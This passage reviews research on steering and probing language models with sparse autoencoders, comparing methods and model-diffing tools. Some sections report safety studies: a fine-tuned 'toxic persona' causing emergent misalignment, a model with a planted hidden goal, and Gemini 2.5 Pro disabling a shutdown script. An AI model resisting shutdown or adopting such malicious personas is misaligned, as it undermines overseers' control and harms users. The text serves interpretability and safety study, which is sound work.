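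Two choices in this experiment favoured the lenses. An answer counted as a success if it contained the topic word, and a lens edit directly raises that word's score. The researchers also replaced each activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so an SAE edit was large even before any steering. The lenses had a smaller advantage on less literal concepts. The logit lens could not steer towards French at all, because no short list of words stands for the whole language. Prompting generally did best for French, religious language and gendered language, and no other method was consistently good.

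The edits from SAE features and the lenses were almost perpendicular, even when both brought up the same topic, so edits of equal size may not have disturbed the models equally. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by matching vectors on KL divergence instead of size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much this choice matters. They compared different edits made with the same SAE features, not SAEs with other methods, but the problem is the same.

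They used pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They moved the activations of a group of 12 features in Llama-3.1-8B from one sentence into the other and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They obtained the activations once from the SAE's encoder and once by fitting them directly to h, then rescaled the second edit to match the first.

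The encoder's edit made the model favour the other answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the two edits had the same length, the second edit failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one where the encoder's edit had failed. When they instead had the same KL divergence, both edits produced the same outcome on all 304 inputs, and the average difference between their effects on the model's preference fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits.

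Matching by KL divergence is not always better. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the two edits agreed most closely when Zhang and colleagues matched their lengths separately at every token. The average difference was 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching. KL matching also uses the model's output on the test inputs, including the probabilities of the two answers. When the researchers left the two answers out of the calculation, agreement became slightly worse on "is" and "are", and worse than with no matching on "himself" and "herself". A claim that one method beats another at equal strength therefore depends on how the researchers matched strength.

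### How far to trust the judge

*AxBench* avoids the question of equal strength by letting every method use the strength at which it scores best, but that makes the ranking depend on the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that GPT-4o-mini had misjudged. A model steered towards Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave the answer no points for the concept. A feature labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), which also got no points. They also asked a small group of Danish students to rate some answers. The students were somewhat more generous on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured any method.

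Language models seem to judge the coherence of a text fairly well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared a Llama model's coherence ratings with human ones, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text. Ratings of whether a text includes a concept are less certain, because they depend on how the judge interprets the concept's label.

*AxBench* could put SAE features at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and also wrote the prompts for the prompting method and the positive examples for fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 and difference in means. These methods therefore all reflect how GPT-4o-mini interprets the concept. An SAE feature's effect is not tailored to that interpretation, so the feature gets a low score if its short label describes the effect badly.

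### Tasks that a program can check

Some tasks, such as following formatting rules, can be scored without a judge. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B to follow such rules without stating them in the prompt, using either difference in means or a single SAE feature. For JSON answers, difference in means succeeded 97.6% of the time and the best SAE feature 43.9%. For lowercase answers, the figures were 95.6% and 92.2%, both higher than the 80.0% for a written instruction. For answers in capital letters, the SAE feature did best at 81.6%, followed by the instruction at 70.1% and difference in means at 65.5%.

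Xie found the features by listing those most active at the end of prompts with the instruction and removing those that were also among the most active without it. Searching the labels would not have worked, because the feature that produced capital letters had a description about rules and conditions in user agreements. The method failed when the instruction was to include a particular word, because almost the same features were active with and without the instruction.

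In a second experiment, Xie steered two Gemma models without chat training to solve mathematical word problems step by step. Constant steering with an SAE feature made the smaller model repeat the word "Since", so the strength had to fall quickly as the answer grew longer:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens written so far, and ω and k set how fast the strength falls. The table gives the share of answers whose last number was correct on two sets of problems, GSM8K and the easier SVAMP. It also gives the results when Xie added a single word to the prompt instead of changing the activations. Each word was either one that the steered models tended to start with or one that gave similar results.

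| Method | GSM8K, 2B model | GSM8K, 9B model | SVAMP, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Difference in means | 12.1% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Adding "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 15.1% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| SAE feature | 16.8% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| Adding "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.4% | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

The SAE feature vector did better in the small model and on SVAMP, while the difference-in-means vector did better on GSM8K in the larger model but made SVAMP results worse than no steering. The SAE scores may be slightly too high because they use the best value of k for each set of problems. Steering did about as well as adding one suitable word in every column, but eight worked examples helped far more. Both vectors seem to have worked mainly by changing how the answer began.

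### When prompting is a fair rival

For a developer who only wants to control a chat model, prompting is the method that others must outperform. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering is at a disadvantage because chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as a controlled form of damage, which makes it less useful in a product. A developer has reason to prefer steering when instructions work badly, as with lower-case answers, or when users may try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

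Prompting cannot replace steering when the aim is to find out what a feature does. If amplifying a feature labeled "baseball" makes a model start to write about baseball, that is evidence that the label describes the feature's effect. Getting the same text with a prompt shows only that the model can write about baseball, not which directions in its activations are involved. For testing a label, the useful comparisons are with random directions and other features, and the rating for including the concept matters more than the overall score. A feature that turns a travel guide to Alabama into one for Beijing scores zero in *AxBench*, even though the change clearly shows whether its label is right.

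## Building one tool from another

Steering with an SAE feature combines two tools, and ReFT-r1 trains a single vector to serve as both a probe and a steering vector. Researchers have also built one tool from another's output or used one to examine another, for example by turning a probe into a steering vector or using an SAE to find out what a steering vector contains. The results can look like agreement between separate methods when they all depend on the same evidence. If the examples were French recipes and English contracts, a probe, a difference in means and the SAE features that best separate the two groups would all mix language with subject matter, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake.

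### From a probe to a steering vector

An SAE probe gives each feature f a weight w_f. Adding up the decoder directions d_f with these weights gives a steering vector:

v = W_dec w = Σ_f w_f d_f

A vector that works well for reading can have side effects when added, even if it is built from the SAE's decoder directions. Suppose an SAE's French feature, with decoder direction (1, 0), is also slightly active on English recipes. A probe for French might correct for this by giving the French feature a weight of 2 and the recipe feature, with decoder direction (0, 1), a weight of −1. The weighted sum of the decoder directions gives the steering vector (2, −1), which makes a text more French but also less like a recipe.

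In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) applied the method to Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out high and low levels of five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on SAE features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, then passed the probe's weights through the SAE's decoder.

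To test the vectors, Yap gave the model 50 tasks in which it could ask the user a question, search the web, run code, or read and write files. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

The steering vectors for different traits changed the model's behaviour in similar ways, although the probes had given little evidence that the traits were connected. Each probe predicted its trait fairly well, and the vectors were almost perpendicular, but most came from different layers, which makes their directions hard to compare. The table shows the effects at strength 2 as Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the typical spread between runs.

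| Vector built for | Not asking the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect the same tendency, acting independently instead of consulting the user. But they produced different kinds of action. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the model never did without steering. Under the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% of tool calls were web searches.

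The evidence for a single shared axis is weaker than the table suggests. A run with no tool calls counts as not asking the user, so the autonomy vector would get a perfect score at strength 5, where it stopped every tool call. The two identical values of 1.29 probably mean that the model never asked the user anything in those runs. Yap also didn't test random vectors, so any large disturbance might make this model ask less. That might explain why the deference vector, which should have led to more questions by this measure, led to fewer.

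Steering revealed a difference between two traits that the probes had not. The probes for tool use and risk-taking used the same SAE at the same layer and were almost equally accurate, explaining 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in the labels. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, while the risk-taking vector made it ask fewer questions but didn't reliably make it take other actions instead. Yap infers that the risk direction predicts behaviour without causing it. But one failed vector doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept, because a direction can be good for reading a concept the model uses and still be bad for steering it.

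Applying the autonomy vector only to the prompt had an effect, but applying it only to the tokens the model generated had no detectable effect. Yap takes this as evidence that processing the prompt already determines whether the model will ask or act. The result may depend on the behaviour or on Qwen's unusual architecture, since Ye and colleagues steered other models on generated tokens alone.

The tasks provide independent evidence about control, because Yap counted tool calls instead of reusing the probes. But the vectors can't be used to confirm that the probes learned the intended traits, since both come from the same prompts. More than half of the pairs came from a small set of templates, and any shortcut a probe learned from them carries over to its vector. Yap didn't compare the vectors with difference-in-means vectors, so it is unclear whether the SAE improved the steering.

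### Cleaning a concept vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used an SAE to remove irrelevant information from the activations before computing a vector. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the activations of the positive and negative examples with an SAE.
2. Find the k features whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
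3. Set all other features to zero, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error.
4. Compute a difference in means, or train a probe, on these cleaned activations.

They tested the vectors on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy, refusal and a wish to survive. The table gives the average increase in the share of answers that showed the intended behaviour.

| Vector | Not cleaned | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
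|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Cleaning helped difference in means slightly at three of the four settings and made the probes worse at all four. The largest gain, 3.7 percentage points, is 11 more successful answers out of 300. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best k for each behaviour, which raises the gain to 6 points. But with only 50 prompts per behaviour, picking the best of four results would produce some gain by luck.

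A little algebra suggests why the effect is small. Write Δz_f for the difference in feature f's average activation between the two groups, and Δe for the difference in average reconstruction error. The difference in means is then exactly

v = Σ_f Δz_f d_f + Δe

Cleaning keeps Δe and the k terms with the largest Δz_f, and drops the rest, so it removes only features that differed little between the groups. This may reduce random noise from a small dataset, but it can't remove a systematic confound. If the French texts were recipes and the English texts were contracts, the recipe feature would differ about as much as the French feature, and cleaning would keep both.

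Zhao and colleagues also added the discarded features back at increasing strength, which generally made steering less successful. This shows that those features can interfere when amplified, but not that they did much harm at their original strength. The SAE adds information from its training data about which directions recur, but choosing which features to keep still relies on the same labels as the original vector.

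### Choosing a vector by the text it produces

Choosing a feature by comparing its activity on two sets of labelled texts, as in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), can select one that responds to a concept but does not produce it when used for steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) reports a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on months following a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

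They therefore developed SAE-targeted steering, which uses the SAE to measure how a steering vector changes the text. They generated text with a steering vector added to the model, then ran that text through the model and recorded the average activation of every SAE feature. From these they subtracted the averages for text written without steering. The result, y, shows which features became more or less common.

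Chalnev and colleagues did this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula to predict the effects of any vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

The column M_j describes how each entry of a steering vector affects feature j, and b describes changes that occur whatever the vector. To increase feature j, they steer with

v = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The second part is meant to counteract the side effects common to all steering. The formula has no explicit penalty for effects on other features, but the training data largely account for them, because the researchers scaled each vector to raise the model's loss by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many features reached that amount at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature was small.

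The researchers tested SAE-targeted steering on nine targets, such as weddings, London and anger, by having the model continue the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the target and how coherent it was, and the researchers scaled both ratings from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. SAE-targeted steering averaged 0.360 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.217 for difference in means. In Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.338 and 0.253.

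Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, extended the method to target several features at once. They compared feature activations on positive and negative examples and kept the largest increases and decreases. They left out features active on more than 1% of tokens, as well as those most active on the marker at the start of a text. They then used Chalnev and colleagues' formula to find a vector with the desired effects. Their comparison of all the methods gave these averages:

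| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature's decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-targeted steering, one feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| SAE-targeted steering, several features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The gains are much larger than those from cleaning, but the comparison favours the new methods. Both teams averaged activations over every token to compute the difference in means, but Ye and colleagues found that using only the last token of the prompt worked better. Soo and colleagues also searched for the best number of features to target. Difference in means still beat their method on four of the nine targets in the larger model. Both teams used models without chat training.

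Part of the score may also come from how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates text full of proper nouns. Steering with only the second part of the formula raised the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72, but it also filled the text with proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have rated such text as more coherent than it was.

Of the combinations so far, this one makes the best use of independent evidence. The effects are measured in text the model wrote, so they don't follow automatically from adding the vector, and a separate model judges the outcome. A misleading feature label would usually lead to a low score. The method still depends on the SAE having a suitable feature. Gemma-2-9B's SAE had none specifically for London, so the researchers had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. They also had to collect new measurements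 for each model and layer.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* describes a more recent method, which chooses a few decoder directions by estimating how close they will bring the model's output probabilities to a set of example texts. The method also estimates their effect on ordinary text to rule out combinations that would make the model unstable.

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) compute a different edit for each text. They train SAEs on attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from. They average the feature activations for each class of labelled examples, then move a new text's features towards the desired average in small steps and decode the result. Jumping straight to the average made the outputs less varied. In one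 test, they asked models for short, safe or long routes through a grid, and the method matched or beat prompting and several kinds of fixed steering vector. A program can check whether a route is valid and how long it is, so errors in the labels don't carry over into the scoring.

### Decomposing a steering vector

A steering vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so one can feed it to an SAE and see which features become active. Researchers noticed that some of these features seemed irrelevant, and that vectors rebuilt from them often steered much worse than the originals. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) later explained why such decompositions are misleading.

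Mayne and colleagues used an SAE to decompose a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE's most active feature had an activation of 95 for this vector and 89 for a vector of zeros, and four of the five most active features were the same for both. The decomposition therefore mostly reflected the SAE itself.

This happens because a steering vector lacks a constant part that ordinary activations contain whatever the text. The encoder's bias compensates for that part. Suppose an ordinary activation scores −90 along a feature's encoder direction and the feature has a bias of 90. The total is zero, so the feature is inactive. The constant part cancels out in a difference between two activations, so the steering vector scores about 0, the total is about 90, and the feature activates. Scaling the steering vector to the length of a typical activation doesn't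 help, because its score stays near zero.

The SAE also can't represent a decrease, because its feature activations are never negative. For example, an SAE might have one feature for French, (1, 0), and one for recipes, (0, 1). If the positive example is a French contract at (3, 0) and the negative one is an English recipe at (0, 4), the steering vector is (3, −4). With no bias, the SAE would give the French feature an activation of 3 and the recipe feature an activation of 0. The decomposition would then suggest that the vector only adds French, although it also removes recipes.

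Such decreases are common. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. A decrease in one feature can also appear as an increase in another. For example, one feature was active on the negative prompts, and a second, rarely active on either kind, pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82). The SAE's decomposition of the steering vector included the second feature, although the vector was more naturally described as reducing the first.

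Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. In the example, this gives +3 for French and −4 for recipes. The SAE receives only real activations, and the differences can be negative. Soo and colleagues' method begins the same way. This decomposition misses Δe, the difference in reconstruction error, which appears in the equation for v in the discussion of cleaning. If Δe is large, the list of features leaves out much of the vector.

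Another repair is to skip the encoder and search for a small set of decoder directions whose weighted sum closely matches the vector, as *Line of Sight* (2025) does in a study of models that process images and text. This avoids the problem with the bias, but when two features point in nearly opposite directions, raising one still looks almost the same as lowering the other. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description may even depend on the text, since the same vector could suppress a feature that is active in one text and activate its opposite in another.

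A single learned feature usually explains little of a steering vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a relative of the SAE to compare two versions of a model, and the best match it found between a learned feature and persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.17. A feature with that similarity accounts for only about 3% of the vector's squared length.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch by training a new SAE on differences between activations. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one and take the difference. The SAE has only 16 features. It has no decoder bias, so it approximates each difference as a weighted sum of decoder directions. A concept that becomes weaker can have its own direction, pointing the opposite way. To name each direction, they steer a model with it and ask GPT-5.4 what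 changed.

When they subtracted activations on general instructions from those on medical questions, they found separate directions for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and research findings. To test consistency, they steered with each vector on 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept the vector added each time, and measured how similar these concepts were. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity for the medical directions was 0.41–0.46, compared with 0.14–0.18 for the full difference in means. The new directions were more consistent in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the difference in means happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks.

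The SAE accounts for only part of the improvement in consistency. The researchers had discarded directions with unclear or overlapping effects, and doing the same with randomly chosen differences also improved consistency, though usually less. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave similar or better consistency in most combinations. The SAE's directions were often more specific, and allowing more directions produced finer distinctions with the SAE but not with singular value decomposition.

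*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains mathematically how a method can identify the space that several concepts span but choose the wrong directions within it. Each resulting vector can then change all of those concepts. Correcting this requires pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

The directions that Hiramatsu and colleagues found depend on the random seed, the number of features and the data, although the concepts were broadly similar across seeds. Their method also needs thousands of examples and relies on language models to name, select and score the directions, with no human ratings as a check. The steering tests on new instructions are evidence about what each direction does, but they don't establish which directions belong to the concept the developer had in mind, because a confound in the original texts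 would also produce a consistent direction. The researchers also removed an unwanted component from a vector built from unsafe and safe answers. Removing it changed the models' behaviour as predicted at the earlier of two layers but had little or no effect at the later one, so even a clearly labelled component may have little influence on behaviour.

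## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

Probes and contrastive steering vectors are useful only once someone has guessed which concept matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment in which guessing was the hard part. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find out what it was.

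An SAE gives investigators thousands of candidate concepts to look through, and the essay lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. The main strength of the hidden-goal experiment is that the organisers know the right answer, so they can count a plausible but wrong explanation as a failure. But investigators can also question the model directly, so finding the goal doesn't prove that they needed an SAE.

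### From a difference to a tested hypothesis

Most searches with an SAE start from a comparison, either between two sets of text or between two versions of a model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare sets of text in four steps:

1. Run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record each SAE feature's highest activation.
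2. For each feature, calculate the share of texts in each set that activate it, and rank the features by the difference.
3. Write new descriptions of the top 200 features from the texts that activate them, and have a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses.
4. Have a language model check every text for each hypothesised property, without using the SAE.

Suppose a feature labelled "asks the user a question" is active in 30% of one model's answers and 10% of another's. If the language model then finds such questions in 12% and 11% of the answers, the feature reflects a real difference between the two models' answers, but its label is wrong.

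The researchers first tried the ranking on texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. They scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones. They then compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. For example, one riddle was about a carton of eggs but ended with a question about how many had left "the basket", and Grok-4 pointed out that there had been no earlier mention of a basket.

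Because a separate model processes the text, this method works on text from any source, including models whose activations are not public. It can only find what is in the text, so finding out what changed inside a model requires that model's own activations.

### A persona that fine-tuning strengthened

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The difference in mean activations between the original and fine-tuned models would have given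 a direction for this change, but no explanation of what the direction represented.

The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose, averaged over nine fine-tuned models. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

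The most effective feature ranked 10th. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satire. The ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd, so someone who read only the few with the largest increases would have missed them all.

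Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. The steering results support this explanation, especially because they hold in both directions and across several fine-tuned models. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers used the same 44 questions to rank, select and test the features. On a broader set of questions, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, so it accounts for only part of the misbehaviour.

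The feature also gave an early warning, with its activation rising substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test detected a problem only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But by this stage the researchers were monitoring a known concept, and an ordinary probe might have worked just as well.

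The study was also an easier case than a real search for unknown problems. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that provoked it and could grade the answers automatically. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning texts. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Reading the top 100 might therefore have alerted them to the problem, but testing the features by steering would still have required knowing which behaviour to measure.

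A ranking like this can also fill up with features for the subject of the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose a car-repair feature rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in both models, while a persona feature rises from 0.1 to 0.4 only in the misaligned one. The car-repair feature would rank higher in a comparison with the original model, but in a comparison with the harmless model its difference is zero, while the persona feature's is still 0.3.

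*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the persona exists before harmful fine-tuning. It extracts persona directions from the model at that stage and compares their effects with those of the same number of random directions. This is better evidence that the persona helps cause the misalignment than finding it in an already misaligned model.

### Hypotheses about labelled text

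Sometimes researchers have labels for an outcome but don't know which concepts predict it. For example, they may know which headlines people clicked on but not why. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for this situation. It trains a small SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, uses a regression to select 20 features that predict the outcome, and has GPT-4o describe each one. A second language model then marks which texts in a separate test set fit each description, and the final test uses only these marks.

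A formula shows how much a poor description can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ is small if the description fits nearly the same texts as the feature. Suppose headlines that activate a feature win 60% of comparisons and the others win 45%, so S(feature) is 0.15. The feature and its description each apply to 5% of headlines. If 95% of the headlines that fit one also fit the other, δ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and the description must have an S of at least 0.10. If the overlap is only 80%, δ is 0.21 and the formula guarantees nothing. The final test is therefore essential.

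Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name the network's neurons. BERTopic groups texts into topics. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many were statistically significant on the test set.

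| Method | Headline clicks | Restaurant ratings | Party of US congressional speakers | Total of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks and those with a question for the reader got fewer. In earlier research, lists of phrases typical of each party predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74.

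The advantage was smaller when all 20 hypotheses were used together to predict the outcome. On headlines, HypotheSAEs had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative. HypoGeniC did slightly better than HypotheSAEs on restaurant ratings, but its best predictors included disappointment with the meal, which almost restates the rating. To limit costs, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews.

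The hypotheses describe correlations between features of headlines and clicks. The website showed each user one of two headlines at random, so the headlines caused the difference in clicks, but two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways. Showing that surprise attracts readers would require pairs of headlines that differ only in how surprising they are.

### Chance findings and missing features

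If none of 2.1 million features were related to a behaviour, about 105,000 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. HypotheSAEs avoids this problem by selecting features on one set of texts and testing the resulting 20 hypotheses on another. The correction for chance then covers only those 20 tests, so each hypothesis must pass at 0.25% (0.05/20). *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends matching a large-scale search for hypotheses with equally large-scale testing.

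*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests features against decoys. For each of 512 features in a small language model, Enkhbayar generated a decoy that had similar correlations with the other features but no information about whether a film review was positive. A classifier received the real features and the decoys together. The number of decoys that clearly outperform their real counterparts gives an estimate of how many real features succeed by luck. 129 features passed with the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%.

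Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a useful feature can also fail because another feature contains the same information or because there are too few reviews. The method also relied on feature activations being roughly normally distributed, although most are zero most of the time. The 512 features tested were the most active of 32,768, so the experiment excluded the rare ones.

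Misleading feature labels do less harm when researchers are discovering concepts than when they are detecting known ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can look for that concept in the texts without using the feature. A wrong label then leads to a hypothesis that fails when tested, whereas a detector that relies on the label gives wrong answers.

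Later tests cannot recover a concept that was never among the candidates. Paulo and Belrose found that a single SAE misses interpretable features that another training run would find. People may also remove features on purpose. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, which released it, had removed many harmful features. Someone using it to look for dangerous behaviour could therefore miss the relevant features.

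### Asking a language model instead

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with a simpler way to find differences between two sets of text, in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers and its lists are then summarised or grouped. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE was also more reliable at finding unusual combinations. The researchers hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE found the pairings, while the language model's success depended on the order of the texts.

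*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improves the language-model method and finds that the two methods perform about equally well. It also criticises the earlier measure, the difference in how often a property occurs. Suppose one property appears in 10% of answer pairs, always in model A's answer. Another appears in every pair, in A's answer 55% of the time and in B's 45%. Both give a difference of 10 percentage points, but only the first reliably distinguishes the models. The paper therefore measures separately how often each hypothesis applies to new answers and how often it correctly identifies the model when it does.

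Three comparisons used answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, both the SAE and the language model found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the language model reported that the Qwen model's answers had also shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. In the second, both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language model described this as organising information in tables, while the SAE's hypothesis mentioned the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables.

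In the third comparison, neither method found the planted behaviour. The researchers used a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman, but the assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts. Both methods read only the answers, so the failure doesn't show whether an SAE applied to Gemma's own activations would have found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

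Language models are also catching up with SAEs at generating hypotheses about labelled text. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that an AI agent found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size tested, and that its computing needs grew at a similar rate. For text alone, the main reasons to use an SAE are now that it needs little compute to make many comparisons and that it detects small details. Its clearest advantage is in searching a model's activations for something the model hasn't written.

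### Discovery, proxy tasks and the case for fuller understanding

Google DeepMind concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. It cites the discovery of features that respond to names according to whether the model can recall facts about them. Steering with these features made the model make up facts about unfamiliar names or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. For a known target, it cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, where a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best.

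Peng, Movva and their co-authors make the same distinction, noting that SAEs have done badly at tasks where the concept is an input, such as detection and steering, and well at tasks where it is the output. They don't claim the rule is strict, and results from Kempf and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have looked so strong at discovery partly because the competing methods were less developed.

*A Pragmatic Vision* argues more broadly that researchers should judge their methods on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. Finding a planted goal, for example, is a proxy for finding dangerous goals in future models. The paper also argues that researchers should try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team did not need to examine its activations. They read its written reasoning and found that conflicting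 instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The essay acknowledges that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would pass a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. A tool that finds planted goals might rely on traces of the fine-tuning that planted them, which a goal acquired in ordinary training would not leave. The essay advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy might fail and to test it on different data. But this requires someone to think of the failure first, and the same difficulty limits probes.

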